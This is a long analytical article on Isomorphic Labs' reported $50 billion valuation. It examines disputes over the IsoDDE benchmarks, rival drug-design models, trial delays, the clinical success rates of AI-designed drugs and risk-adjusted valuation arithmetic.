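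Ramy Farid, Schrödinger's chief executive, objected to the comparison with physics-based methods. He told Endpoints News that Isomorphic had not explained in enough detail how it reported those results, which "could easily lead to incorrect conclusions". Farid has a commercial interest because Schrödinger sells the product that IsoDDE is supposed to beat, but Pat Walters, a veteran of computational drug discovery, had a similar complaint. Walters said information about the test cases can easily leak into the training data of a model that predicts binding, and that Isomorphic had not described how it kept the two separate.

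The leakage problem is probably most serious for the binding-strength scores. According to *STORM* (2026), a November paper on a rival model, Isomorphic gives a cutoff date for its training data but does not disclose what the data contain. A cutoff date excludes structures published later, but it does much less to prevent leakage in the physics-based benchmarks, because most of their measurements come from older papers. Isomorphic reports that IsoDDE's accuracy was about the same for molecules with low, medium and high similarity to known ones, which is some evidence against simple memorisation. *STORM* nevertheless leaves IsoDDE out of its comparison, on the grounds that its higher scores might only reflect different training data.

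Diego del Alamo, a computational biologist at the drugmaker Takeda, wrote on X that Isomorphic had tried hard to get access to drugmakers' private protein structures, and that outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from extra data. If the training set included private structures resembling the test cases, the "unfamiliar" cases were more familiar to IsoDDE than to AlphaFold 3.

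The company has answered these criticisms only in part. Michael Schaarschmidt, its director of machine learning, told Endpoints News that the gains came from a "combination of everything", including real changes to the model's architecture. He told Nature that the company uses public data, synthetic data and sources it tries to license. Jaderberg said that Isomorphic had built other versions of IsoDDE with different data sources, including some for its partners, and that it had no plans to reveal its methods. Neither said whether the version in the report was trained on private structures. It cannot have been trained on MSD's data, because the collaboration that Robinson describes began nine months later.

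The source of the improvement matters for the valuation because it affects how long Isomorphic's lead will last. Rivals came close to matching AlphaFold 3 within about two years of its release, but they had a published paper to work from. If IsoDDE's advantage comes mainly from better algorithms, other groups may find similar ones, and researchers who change jobs may take some of the ideas with them. Private data would be harder to copy, though drugmakers could license the same data to a competitor. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2 and runs the company behind it, doubts that private data was essential, because his own team was getting large gains from public data. He has an interest in this being true, but he has also worked on the same problem himself.

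### Rival models

The open models that other groups have tested on the hardest cases have not caught up. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (September 2026) compares four models on 90 molecules from the least familiar group of Runs N' Poses. Each model made 25 attempts per molecule, and the percentages count only the attempt with the highest confidence score. The researchers developed an add-on called SoupFold and applied it to three of the models.

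| Model | Correct | Correct with SoupFold |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 28.9% | – |
| ESMFold2 | 27.8% | 28.9% |
| Protenix | 21.1% | 25.6% |
| OpenDDE | 15.6% | 24.4% |

AlphaFold 3 scored 28.9 per cent here and 23.3 per cent in Isomorphic's report, so the choice of cases and settings affects the score. IsoDDE's 50 per cent is more than twice the lower figure but only 1.7 times the higher one. With only 90 cases in the group, a score of 50 per cent also has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. But even 40 per cent would be well ahead of every model in the table, seven months after Isomorphic published its result.

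OpenDDE shows how uneven the open projects are. Its developers released it in July with *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026). They concentrated on antibodies and other pairs of proteins, and found that success with these had little connection to placing small molecules correctly. They acknowledge that a lack of public information limits their comparison with IsoDDE, and that molecule design and binding strength prediction are still to be added.

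Boltz-2 is the most widely used open model that predicts binding strength as well as structure, according to *STORM*. It did very badly on Isomorphic's antibody test, but it had been released in June 2025, eight months before Isomorphic's report. Corso told Endpoints News in February that the field would have a "significantly better model soon". In November, *STORM* still used Boltz-2 to represent the structure-based methods, and listed two newer competitors in predicting binding strength, TerraBind, which is closed, and SandboxAQ's AQAffinity, which is open. *Ruby* (2026), another November paper, presents another model for predicting potency and describes it as state of the art.

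IsoDDE's closest competitors may be models that outsiders cannot test. Chai Discovery, Nabla Bio and Iambic keep Chai-2, JAM and NeuralPLexer3 private. Nobody has published a test of these models and IsoDDE on the same cases under the same conditions, so one of them may match IsoDDE at some tasks. Investors and drugmakers can ask each company for a private demonstration on proteins whose structures have never been published, which would be a much better test than any public benchmark. OpenAI and Anthropic, which Dogum lists among the year's new entrants to biotech, may also become competitors.

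IsoDDE thus probably had the best published results in February and may still have them for small molecules. Isomorphic has presumably improved it since, because Jaderberg said in an interview with Isomorphic Labs (2025) that the models were getting better every week. The value of this lead depends on whether better predictions produce better drugs, and showing that requires evidence from the company's own programmes.

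### Drug programmes and laboratory results

It is unclear whether the more than 20 programmes Hassabis mentioned in November include the partners' programmes. If they do, these could account for much of the total, since the Novartis contracts alone allow for up to six. Isomorphic Labs says on its website that its own leading programmes, in oncology and immunology, are "now advancing towards the clinic". Cereblon and NKG2D were test cases for the engine, and Isomorphic has not said that it is developing drugs against either.

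The fullest public account of its laboratory work concerns a protein identified only as "Target D". Jaderberg described the project in an essay for the company's fifth anniversary. 新智元's *哈萨比斯嫡系交卷！AI用几天打穿10的60次方化学宇宙，制药业迎“iPhone时刻* (2026) reported on the essay in October. A drug designer specifies for the engine the target, the desired effect on it, selectivity, solubility and the ability to enter cells. An AI agent then proposes and scores molecules for two to four days. It starts with a wide range of chemical structures and gradually narrows to the most promising, looking for molecules in which no property can be improved without worsening another.

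Isomorphic's scientists made some of these molecules, measured their effect at different concentrations, and compared them with reference molecules that human experts had taken three to five years to develop. According to 新智元, the AI's molecules performed extremely well on every measure and gave the company a good starting point for further development. The article also reports that IsoDDE has led to new biological mechanisms and to molecules that open previously unknown pockets, and that laboratory experiments confirmed their effects.

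If Target D is typical, the engine could remove years from the early part of drug discovery. But Isomorphic chose this example out of more than 20 programmes, and 新智元's enthusiastic article gives no measured potencies and does not identify the reference molecules. Its headline, about conquering a chemical universe of 10<sup>60</sup> possible molecules in days, also exaggerates the search. A computer that scored a billion molecules every second for four days would get through fewer than 10<sup>15</sup>, so the engine's achievement, if the results hold up, is choosing well which tiny fraction to examine.

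Jaderberg has also described the drugs as unusually potent. At a WIRED event in April 2026, he said that patients could take them "at a much lower dose" with fewer side effects, according to *AI-Designed Drugs by a DeepMind Spinoff Are Headed to Human Trials*. This is plausible because a molecule that binds its target more tightly can work at a lower concentration, which leaves less of it to affect other proteins. But potency does not reduce harm that comes from acting on the target itself. The published benchmarks also do not cover how the body absorbs and breaks down a drug or whether the drug damages the liver.

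Animal tests would answer some of these questions, but Isomorphic Labs did not say which tests produced the "positive preclinical results" it reported in November. The phrase could refer to a drug that shrank tumours in mice at a safe dose, or to a much earlier result in cell cultures. Drugmakers often hold back such data until their patents are in place, so its absence is not a sign of failure. But without the data, outsiders can judge the drugs only by the company's own descriptions.

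### The first human trial

Isomorphic has moved the expected date of its first trial from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026, and now gives no date. Fortune's *Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs has grand ambitions* (2025) reported that by the summer of 2025 the company was preparing for human trials. Hassabis had earlier given the end of that year as the target. He later told Endpoints News that he had misspoken, and that the date was for choosing Isomorphic's first candidate for preclinical development.

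In February 2026, Jaderberg told Endpoints News that the company was "pushing really hard toward the clinic" and that there had been no delays. The target was then the end of that year. By November, Dina reported, Hassabis no longer gave a date and said only that there would be more to announce in 2027.

Hassabis's explanation of the 2025 date is believable, because a chief executive might describe either choosing a candidate or starting a trial as reaching development. It also makes the later target look ambitious. Choosing a candidate at the end of 2025 and starting a trial at the end of 2026 would leave about 12 months for preclinical work, whereas Sertkaya and colleagues found an average of 31 months. A delay of several months would not be unusual.

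A clinical trial now looks unlikely to start in 2026. In the United States, a company generally has to wait 30 days after applying to the FDA before giving a new drug to people, so an application filed after 1 December would be too late. Isomorphic may have applied earlier without announcing it, or may plan to start in another country, but Hassabis's reference to 2027 suggests otherwise.

The delay itself would cost investors little if it affected only one drug. If every programme fell a year behind, the present value of all future profits would drop by about a tenth at the 11 per cent discount rate that Sertkaya and colleagues use. On a $50 billion valuation, that is about $5 billion, roughly as much as Isomorphic raised in the round.

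## How AI-designed drugs have fared in clinical trials

Isomorphic has no results in people, so the closest evidence comes from other companies that used AI to find or design their drugs. These drugs seem to pass phase 1 more often than usual, but they have shown no clear advantage in phase 2, the first real test of whether a drug works. None has full FDA approval, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, last checked on 18 November 2026.

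### Ordinary success rates

*Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors* (2021), by the trade association BIO and its partners, tracks 9,704 drug programmes from 2011 to 2020. The FDA publishes rougher figures, which AIAIAI.FYI reproduces.

| Step | BIO | FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 to phase 2 | 52.0% | About 70% |
| Phase 2 to phase 3 | 28.9% | About 33% |
| Phase 3 to application | 57.8% | 25–30% |
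| Application to approval | 90.6% | – |
| Phase 1 to approval | 7.9% | – |

The two sources disagree most about phase 3. The calculations below use BIO's figures because they come from a known set of programmes and years. Sertkaya and colleagues' cost estimates use a one-in-eight chance of approval, which is higher than BIO's 7.9 per cent, so even the ordinary approval rate is uncertain.

The odds also vary by disease. In BIO's data, the likelihood of approval from phase 1 was 5.3 per cent for cancer drugs and 10.7 per cent for autoimmune drugs. Isomorphic's own programmes are in two fields close to these. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a review from September 2026, puts a cancer drug's chance of passing all three phases below 5 per cent.

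Success in phase 2 changes a drug's prospects more than success at any other step. At BIO's rates, a drug has about a 15 per cent chance of approval when it enters phase 2 and about a 52 per cent chance when it enters phase 3.

### AI-discovered drugs as a group

In 2024, Jayatunga and colleagues at the consultancy BCG published the first count of AI-discovered drugs in trials. They searched the pipelines of more than 100 biotech companies built around AI and found 75 compounds that had entered human trials since 2015. *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, by Meier, Markey and van Langen of BCG, describes the work as a first analysis.

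Of the 24 compounds with phase 1 results, 21 (87.5 per cent) succeeded. Only ten had phase 2 results, and four of those succeeded. According to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, the definition of "AI-discovered" was broad, covering small molecules, biological drugs and vaccines that AI had found, existing drugs that AI had matched to new diseases, and compounds aimed at targets that AI had picked. A system like IsoDDE mainly finds new drugs.

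Luck alone probably doesn't explain the phase 1 result. If 24 ordinary drugs each had a 52 per cent chance of passing, which is BIO's figure, 21 or more would pass less than once in a thousand tries. Even at the FDA's 70 per cent, that would happen about once in 24 tries.

Selection is a more serious concern. Existing drugs have often been through safety tests already, so including them raises the phase 1 success rate. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* also cites an argument by Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less common. An AI company with one or two drugs may push a mediocre one into phase 2 that a large drugmaker would have dropped.

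The phase 2 sample is too small to support firm conclusions. With four successes in ten, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 69 per cent. Reviewers usually call the result average because they compare it with a historical rate of about 40 per cent. Compared with BIO's rate of 29 per cent, it looks somewhat better than average, but one fewer success would have removed that advantage. Reliably distinguishing a true rate of 40 per cent from one of 29 per cent would take roughly 140 phase 2 results.

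Dubach estimates that if both of the study's rates held, the overall likelihood of approval would rise from 5–10 per cent to 9–18 per cent. Most of that gain would come from phase 1, but if companies are letting weaker drugs through that phase, some of the gain will disappear in later ones.

Later reviews have added opinions but little new data. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*, from 2025, concluded that AI compounds advance through trials at about the same rate as others, and that too few had finished trials for a firm comparison. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, from October 2026, still relies on the 2024 analysis but warns that its sample was small and not random.

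*Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), published in Nature Reviews Drug Discovery, is the most critical of the recent papers and calls AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) reports the paper's finding that AI had become good at identifying candidates but had done little to show that they would work in people. Venture capitalists have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade, but very few of the resulting medicines have got beyond phase 2.

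### The most advanced drugs

There are so few results that individual drugs are more informative than the averages. The drugs also differ in what AI contributed to them, so some are more relevant to Isomorphic than others.

| Drug and disease | Company | Role of AI | Target already proven in patients? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib, psoriasis | Nimbus, then Takeda | Helped to choose the molecule | Yes | FDA decision due in mid-March 2027 |
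| GB-0895, severe asthma | Generate Biomedicines | Improved an antibody | Yes | Two phase 3 trials, results expected in late 2028 to early 2029 |
| Rentosertib, lung fibrosis | Insilico Medicine | Chose the target and designed the molecule | No | Phase 3, results expected in October 2029 |
| REC-994, malformed blood vessels in the brain | Recursion | Matched an existing compound to the disease | No | Discontinued in 2025 |

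Rentosertib is the best test of AI across the whole discovery process. It is designed to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease of unknown cause that scars the lungs. Insilico used one AI system to pick the target, a protein called TNIK, and another to design a molecule that blocks it. The company reported in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* that it went from target to preclinical candidate in about 18 months, a quarter of the six years that Isomorphic gives as the industry average. The drug then passed a phase 1 trial in 78 healthy volunteers.

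In phase 2a, 71 patients in China took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks, alongside their usual medicines. Forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath, rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres at the highest once-daily dose and fell by 20.3 on placebo, according to *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*. The increase is encouraging because patients with this disease normally lose lung capacity. But each of the four groups had only about 18 people, so a few unusual patients could have shifted an average considerably. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes the drug as safe and tolerable, with rare side effects that included liver toxicity, diarrhoea and low potassium.

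Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the start of a phase 3 trial in July, and the first patient received a dose in September. About 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres will take the drug or a placebo for a year. A clear benefit would show that AI can find both a new target and a molecule for it, which no company has yet demonstrated in a large trial.

### Zasocitinib and its price

Zasocitinib, which the American company Nimbus Therapeutics found in 2020, is closer to approval. Nimbus used physics-based simulation and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds. The simulation software came from Schrödinger, whose FEP+ method Isomorphic used as a benchmark for IsoDDE. Nimbus's head of research, Peter Tummino, rejected the description "first AI-approved drug" in an interview with PharmaVoice. Researchers already knew that blocking the drug's target, an immune-signalling enzyme called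 TYK2, could treat psoriasis, because Bristol Myers Squibb's pill Sotyktu works the same way.

In two phase 3 trials, 69 to 71 per cent of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13 per cent on placebo. Between a quarter and a third of those on zasocitinib had completely clear skin. AJMC (2026) reports that more than 90 per cent of the patients who responded kept the benefit through week 60.

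A third trial compared zasocitinib directly with Sotyktu. After 16 weeks, 36.5 per cent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, against 13.9 per cent on Sotyktu. In *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data* (Stein Gold, 2026), the trial's principal investigator attributed the difference to how selectively each drug acts on TYK2 and how long it blocks IL-23, a signal that drives inflammation.

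This is probably the best clinical evidence for Isomorphic's approach. Both drugs act on the same target in the same disease, so the gap must come largely from the molecules and their doses. A company that consistently designs better molecules could take sales from existing drugs. But the comparison gives no information about untested targets, and Sotyktu was also good enough to win approval.

Takeda agreed to buy zasocitinib in December 2022 for $4 billion upfront, plus up to $2 billion if sales reached certain levels. Nimbus had just reported a successful phase 2b trial, which removed the biggest uncertainty. By comparison, Novartis paid Isomorphic $12.5 million upfront per target in their first contract, before any molecule existed. The upfront prices differ by a factor of 320, mostly because zasocitinib had already passed years of trials. The two deals are not equivalent, because Novartis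 also owes milestone payments and royalties.

The purchase now looks sensible. *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test* (Gardner, 2026) reported that the result could give Takeda a commercial advantage. Some analysts expect sales to peak at $5 billion a year if regulators also approve the drug for other diseases, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Takeda's own estimate goes as high as $6 billion, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda looks to 2026 FDA filing for its Sotyktu rival zasocitinib*. Such forecasts can be badly wrong. Bristol Myers Squibb expected Sotyktu to sell more than $1 billion a year, but it brought in only $291 million in 2025.

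### Drugs that failed

Recursion photographs huge numbers of cells and uses AI to find compounds that make diseased cells look healthy. This led it to try REC-994, an existing compound, against cerebral cavernous malformation, in which clusters of abnormal blood vessels form in the brain. A phase 2 trial of 62 patients met its main goal, which was safety, and there were early signs on scans that the highest dose might be shrinking the lesions. Longer follow-up did not confirm the effect. In May 2025 Recursion dropped REC-994 and two other drugs, one for a genetic disorder that causes nerve tumours and one for a bowel infection.

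A June 2026 review of such failures, *AI in Drug Discovery*, links the weak REC-994 results to a wider restructuring of Recursion's pipeline. The failure has limited relevance to Isomorphic because Recursion's AI found a new use for an existing compound rather than designing one. But it shows how easily an effect in cells can fail to carry over to patients.

Other AI companies have had similar trouble. Exscientia stopped a cancer programme after a competitor's data suggested that drugs of that type had little effect, a problem that improving its own molecule was unlikely to fix. BenevolentAI cut 30 per cent of its staff after its lead drug did not work. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that Verge Genomics used AI to find a candidate for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, but that the drug got no further than an early trial. DSP-1181, one of the first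 AI-designed molecules to enter human trials, had a good safety record in phase 1, but its developers dropped it.

More than nine in ten ordinary drugs that enter phase 1 also fail, so these failures do not show that AI-designed drugs are worse than average. Where the cause is public, the drug usually failed because it had too little effect on the disease.

### Whether better molecules can raise phase 2 success

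Phase 1 trials mostly test the molecule itself, while Phase 2 trials also test whether acting on its target helps patients with the disease, so a molecule that binds perfectly to the wrong target will still fail. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* uses this distinction to explain why AI-designed drugs do well in Phase 1 and about average in Phase 2.

Even a drug with the right target can be toxic because healthy tissue needs the same protein or because the molecule breaks down into something harmful. It may also never reach the diseased tissue. The supplement to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* notes that the search for a binding molecule considers only some of the properties a drug needs.

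The benefit of better molecular design depends on how many drugs fail in phase 2 because of a flawed molecule rather than the wrong target. If 40 per cent of drugs entering phase 2 had the right target, perfect molecules would raise phase 2 success from BIO's figure of 29 per cent to 40 per cent, and the likelihood of approval from phase 1 to about 11 per cent. If 70 per cent had the right target, perfect molecules would raise those figures to 70 per cent and about 19 per cent. Nobody knows the true share, and it probably differs between diseases.

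There is a good argument that better design would also lead to better targets. If IsoDDE can find usable pockets on proteins that drugmakers had given up on, Isomorphic could choose targets more for their proven links to a disease and less for how easily a drug can bind to them. The gain could be large, because *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel et al., 2024) found that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed when human genetics supported the link between target and disease.

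Better molecules would also make failures more informative. When a weak drug fails, its developer often cannot tell whether the target was wrong or the dose was too low to block it fully. Patients can usually take a more selective drug at a higher dose before side effects appear, so a negative result is more likely to mean the target was wrong. Dubach considers it plausible but unproven that better structural models will eventually raise phase 2 success rates.

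Sceptics reply that the missing information is about biology, and that better models of molecules cannot supply it. Primack and Rychlewski quote the chemist Derek Lowe, who doubts that researchers know how to clean up existing cell data for AI, or even whether it can be done. Robert Nelsen of the venture firm Arch, who is much more optimistic about AI, also told them that models of biology need more data. Isomorphic seems to agree, since it plans to spend some of its new money on biological models, but it has published no results from that work.

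Another objection is that AI will produce more drug candidates than the industry can test. *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) compares phase 2 to a slow toll booth, where a Ferrari waits as long as any other car. Bijan Salehizadeh of NaviMed Capital expects AI to help with paperwork and statistics but not with enrolling patients at hundreds of hospitals.

This is a bigger problem for the industry as a whole than for Isomorphic. Sertkaya and colleagues put the average cash cost of a phase 2 trial at $21 million, so 50 trials would cost about $1 billion, which Isomorphic can afford but most of its rivals cannot. Even if its drugs succeeded at only the ordinary rate of 29 per cent, about 14 of the 50 would go on to phase 3. But Isomorphic has not yet started its first phase 1 trial, and it would need 50 drugs to pass phase 1 before it could run that many phase 2 trials.

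On average, a drug takes 44 months to go from the start of phase 1 to the start of phase 3. If Isomorphic doses its first patient in 2027, it will probably not have a full phase 2 result until late 2030 or 2031, after results from the rentosertib and GB-0895 trials are due.

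## What sales or how many drugs would support $50 billion

To justify a $50 billion valuation, Isomorphic would need roughly 30 to 40 approved drugs that each sell $2 billion a year at their peak, or about a dozen that each sell $5 billion. At ordinary success rates, it would have to start hundreds of programmes to get that many approvals, and it has just over 20. Most of the reported price must therefore be for drugs that Isomorphic has not yet begun to design. The calculations in this section illustrate what an investor would have to believe to pay this price, and they depend heavily on a few uncertain inputs.

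### The valuation formula

Biotech investors usually value an unfinished drug by its risk-adjusted net present value (rNPV), which is its expected future profit, multiplied by the chance of earning it and discounted for the wait. WIPO's *Intellectual Property Valuation in Biotechnology and Pharmaceuticals* (2025), a guide from the UN's intellectual property agency, calls it the "de facto valuation method" for the sector. A simplified version is:

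rNPV = (p × V) ÷ (1 + r)<sup>t</sup> − C

Here p is the chance of approval, V is the value at launch of all later profits, r is the discount rate, and t is the number of years until launch. C is the expected development cost, in which each trial's cost is multiplied by the chance that the drug reaches that trial.

If the reported $50 billion is post-money, $5 billion is the new cash, so the rest of the company has to be worth $45 billion. Suppose each programme has a 5.5 per cent chance of producing a drug worth $5 billion at launch in eight years. At a discount rate of 11 per cent, each programme is worth about $119 million today before costs, and Isomorphic would need about 377 of them. If the chance is 20 per cent and the wait is five years, each programme is worth about $593 million, and 76 would be enough.

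WIPO gives a less optimistic example, a cystic fibrosis drug in phase 1 with peak sales of $420 million a year and a 17 per cent chance of approval. At a 10 per cent discount rate, and counting sales only up to the peak, the drug is worth $70 million. About 640 such drugs, all already in human trials, would be worth $45 billion.

Some investors account for the risk of failure with a much higher discount rate instead of a separate chance of approval. Analysis Group's *Finding Common Ground* illustrates this with a drug that would be worth $5 billion in ten years if it succeeded. Alacrita's *Valuing Pharmaceutical Assets* cites a survey of 242 biotech professionals who used an average rate of 40.1 per cent for early-stage projects. At that rate, the $5 billion drug is worth about $172 million today, and Isomorphic would need about 260 such drugs. Adjusting for the chance of approval as well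 would count the risk of failure twice.

### More realistic inputs

The chance that a drug entering phase 1 will be approved has fallen since BIO published its figure of 7.9 per cent. Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024) puts it at 6.7 per cent, based on data from 2014 to 2023. Isomorphic's drugs are still preclinical, and Sertkaya and colleagues' figures imply that about 68 per cent of drugs that start preclinical testing reach phase 1. Multiplying the two rates gives a drug starting preclinical testing a 4.6 per cent chance of approval. For cancer drugs the chance would be about 3 per cent, because MedPath's *Biopharma Clinical Success Rates Drop to 6.7% Amid Evolving R&D Landscape* gives a rate of 4.7 per cent from phase 1.

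AI may improve these odds. *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that 75 per cent of AI-enabled programmes at smaller companies passed phase 1 over the latest three years, though the group is small and its phase 2 results were on par with those of similar companies. With a 75 per cent success rate in phase 1 and BIO's rates for the later steps, a drug entering preclinical testing would have a 7.7 per cent chance of approval, up from 5.4 per cent. To reach 20 per cent, Isomorphic would also have to succeed in about 75 per cent of its phase 2 trials, compared with 29 per cent for ordinary drugs.

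A drug's value at launch depends on its sales. Deloitte found that drugs in the late-stage pipelines of 20 large companies were forecast to reach peak sales averaging $598 million a year. Excluding GLP-1s, a new class of obesity and diabetes drugs, the average was $353 million.

This estimate of a drug's value at launch assumes that sales climb evenly to their peak over five years, stay there until year 12, and then disappear when the patents end. It also assumes that the company keeps half of its sales as profit. This is fairly generous, because manufacturing takes a quarter of sales in WIPO's example, which would leave another quarter for marketing, overheads and tax. At an 11 per cent discount rate, the drug is worth about 2.4 times its peak sales at launch. A drug worth $5 billion at launch would need peak sales of about $2.1 billion, more than three times Deloitte's average.

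Takeda's purchase of zasocitinib provides a rough check on the formula. Analysts expect peak sales of up to $5 billion, which would make the drug worth about $12 billion at launch. When Takeda agreed to buy it in December 2022, the drug was about to enter phase 3 and was a little over four years from launch. Drugs entering phase 3 have a 52 per cent chance of approval, according to BIO. The formula therefore gives a value of about $4 billion, which is what Takeda paid upfront. The match is this close partly by luck, since Takeda did not have today's sales forecasts, but it suggests that the assumptions are reasonable.

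WIPO reports that large drugmakers' cost of capital has been 7 to 9 per cent over the past 15 years and that small biotech companies may pay substantially more. The 11 per cent discount rate that Sertkaya and colleagues use is a reasonable middle figure for a well-funded company without products. The assumed wait is ten years, close to the same study's average from the start of preclinical testing to approval.

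Their average trial costs give an expected discounted development cost of about $25 million per programme at ordinary success rates. The cost rises with the chance of approval, because more drugs reach expensive phase 3 trials. These costs are in 2018 dollars and leave out the years of research before preclinical testing, so they are probably too low.

### How many programmes Isomorphic would need

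The table shows how many programmes would add up to $45 billion if Isomorphic owned every drug outright. AI-designed drugs have so far fallen well short of the 20 per cent row.

| Chance of approval | Expected cost per programme | Peak sales of $598 million | $1 billion | $2 billion | $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | $25 million | No number is enough | 3,100 | 840 | 260 |
| 10% | $32 million | 2,300 | 840 | 320 | 110 |
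| 20% | $41 million | 730 | 350 | 150 | 55 |

With ordinary odds and average sales, each programme would lose a little over $1 million, so running more of them would increase the loss. This fits Deloitte's estimate that large drugmakers earn 7.0 per cent a year on their late-stage drugs, below the 11 per cent assumed here. Without GLP-1s, the return is 2.9 per cent.

Sales also vary widely around the average. About 53 per cent of the entries in Deloitte's data, each a drug paired with one disease, have forecast peak sales below $250 million. A drug with $250 million in peak sales would barely cover its expected costs even with a 20 per cent chance of approval. About 9 per cent of the entries account for around 70 per cent of expected sales. Isomorphic therefore needs some very large successes, because even many approved drugs would not be enough if most sold modestly.

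With 20 programmes, each would have to be worth $2.25 billion today. Even with a 20 per cent chance of approval, each drug would need peak sales of about $13 billion. Deloitte counted only eight entries with forecasts above $10 billion in the pipelines of the 20 companies it covered.

The results also depend heavily on the other inputs. A programme with a 10 per cent chance of approval and $2 billion in peak sales is worth about $139 million today, and Isomorphic would need about 320 of them. At a discount rate of 8 per cent, closer to what a large drugmaker would use, it would need about 190. Halving the wait to five years would reduce the number to about 180, but clinical trials alone now take about ten years.

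Higher costs could wipe out most of the value. Deloitte's estimate of $2.67 billion per launched drug, including failures, works out at $267 million per programme with a 10 per cent chance of approval. If Isomorphic spent this money, on average, halfway through the ten years, the same programme would be worth only about $13 million. Isomorphic should be able to do better, since fewer failures would reduce the cost of each success. But Deloitte has seen no such saving across the industry, and its *Weight loss drugs boom drives pharma R&D returns* concludes that AI is "probably one of the contributors" to the rising cost per drug.

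### Partnered drugs

Suppose a partner covers a drug's trial costs and pays Isomorphic $12.5 million upfront, $400 million in milestones at launch and a 10 per cent royalty on sales. These terms are close to those of the first Novartis contract if every milestone is paid. The table compares this drug with one that Isomorphic owns outright, assuming peak sales of $2 billion for each.

| Chance of approval | Value of an owned drug today | Number needed | Value of a partnered drug today | Number needed |
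|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | $54 million | 840 | $35 million | 1,300 |
| 10% | $139 million | 320 | $61 million | 740 |
| 20% | $301 million | 150 | $109 million | 410 |

Partnerships look better than ownership for drugs with average sales. At a 4.6 per cent chance of approval, a partnered programme would be worth up to $24 million, while an owned one would lose money. But even at $24 million each, Isomorphic would need about 1,900 partnered programmes to support the valuation. Dubach argues that royalties matter only if a drug becomes a blockbuster, usually defined as one with sales above $1 billion a year. The arithmetic supports this, because at average sales the royalties would be worth about $290 million at launch, less than the milestone payments.

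The comparison also helps explain why Isomorphic is developing drugs of its own. At a 20 per cent chance of approval, owning a drug is worth almost three times as much as partnering it. If the company believes its molecules are much better than average, it should want to own as many as it can afford to test.

### Licensing the engine

Isomorphic could also charge drugmakers to use its models, as Schrödinger does with its software. To support $45 billion at ten times revenue, about argenx's multiple, Isomorphic would need $4.5 billion a year in fees. At 27 times revenue, Anthropic's multiple in February, it would need about $1.7 billion, roughly eight times Schrödinger's 2024 revenue.

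Drugmakers could afford fees of $1.7 billion to $4.5 billion. The IQVIA Institute's *Global Trends in R&D 2025* puts large pharmaceutical companies' spending on research and development at $190 billion in 2024, so the fees would be about 1 to 2.4 per cent of that.

Isomorphic does not have this revenue today. If the revenue took five years to build and investors wanted a 20 per cent annual return in the meantime, the fees would have to reach $4 billion to $11 billion. Drugmakers would pay that much only if the engine were clearly better than cheaper rivals and free models. Isomorphic would also be selling its main advantage to companies that compete with its own drugs. Licensing could plausibly provide part of the $45 billion, but so far the company has announced only partnerships on particular targets.

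### The return investors need

The investors in the November round presumably hope Isomorphic will be worth much more than $50 billion. Venture funds typically want to sell or reassess an investment after three to seven years, according to WIPO. A return of 20 per cent a year is a reasonable target for a risky company. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* cites a PitchBook figure of 19.5 per cent a year for life-science venture investments that began between 2012 and 2014.

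An investor seeking 20 per cent a year would need Isomorphic to be worth about $86 billion after three years, or about $179 billion after seven, which is more than twice Moderna's market value in the Alpha Spread list. A more patient investor such as Alphabet, content with 11 per cent a year, would need it to be worth about $104 billion after seven years.

These figures assume that Isomorphic sells no more shares. If it sold a fifth of the company to new investors in later rounds, it would have to be worth about $224 billion after seven years for the current investors to earn their 20 per cent a year. The target is also an average across good and bad outcomes. If the company had an even chance of ending up worthless, it would have to be worth about $358 billion in the good case, assuming it sold no more shares.

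At the current pace of clinical development, a drug that enters phase 1 in 2027 would still be in trials in November 2033, seven years after the round. Investors who want to sell by then will therefore need buyers willing to pay for drugs not yet on the market, probably based on phase 2 results.

### The case for paying for a platform

The calculations for owned and partnered drugs count programmes one at a time, but GEN's *Pharma Races to Scale AI as Billions Flow into Drug Discovery* reports that investors are putting billions into platforms that could design many drugs. Isomorphic Labs quotes Hassabis as saying that success "isn't just coming up with one medicine".

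Pharma Focus Asia's *Rethinking Biotech Valuation* recommends valuing current programmes separately from the option to start new ones, to avoid counting the same drugs twice. If each of 20 current programmes has a 10 per cent chance of approval and $2 billion in peak sales, together they are worth about $2.8 billion. That leaves about $42 billion for the platform.

The value of a steady stream of new programmes is the number started each year times the value of each, divided by the discount rate. To be worth $42 billion, the platform would have to start about 33 programmes a year indefinitely, each as good as those above. They would lead to three or four approvals a year, about 4 per cent of the 79 new drugs that the IQVIA Institute counted worldwide in 2025. Starting this many programmes each year would eventually cost about $1.5 billion a year in cash, based on Sertkaya and colleagues'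 cost figures.

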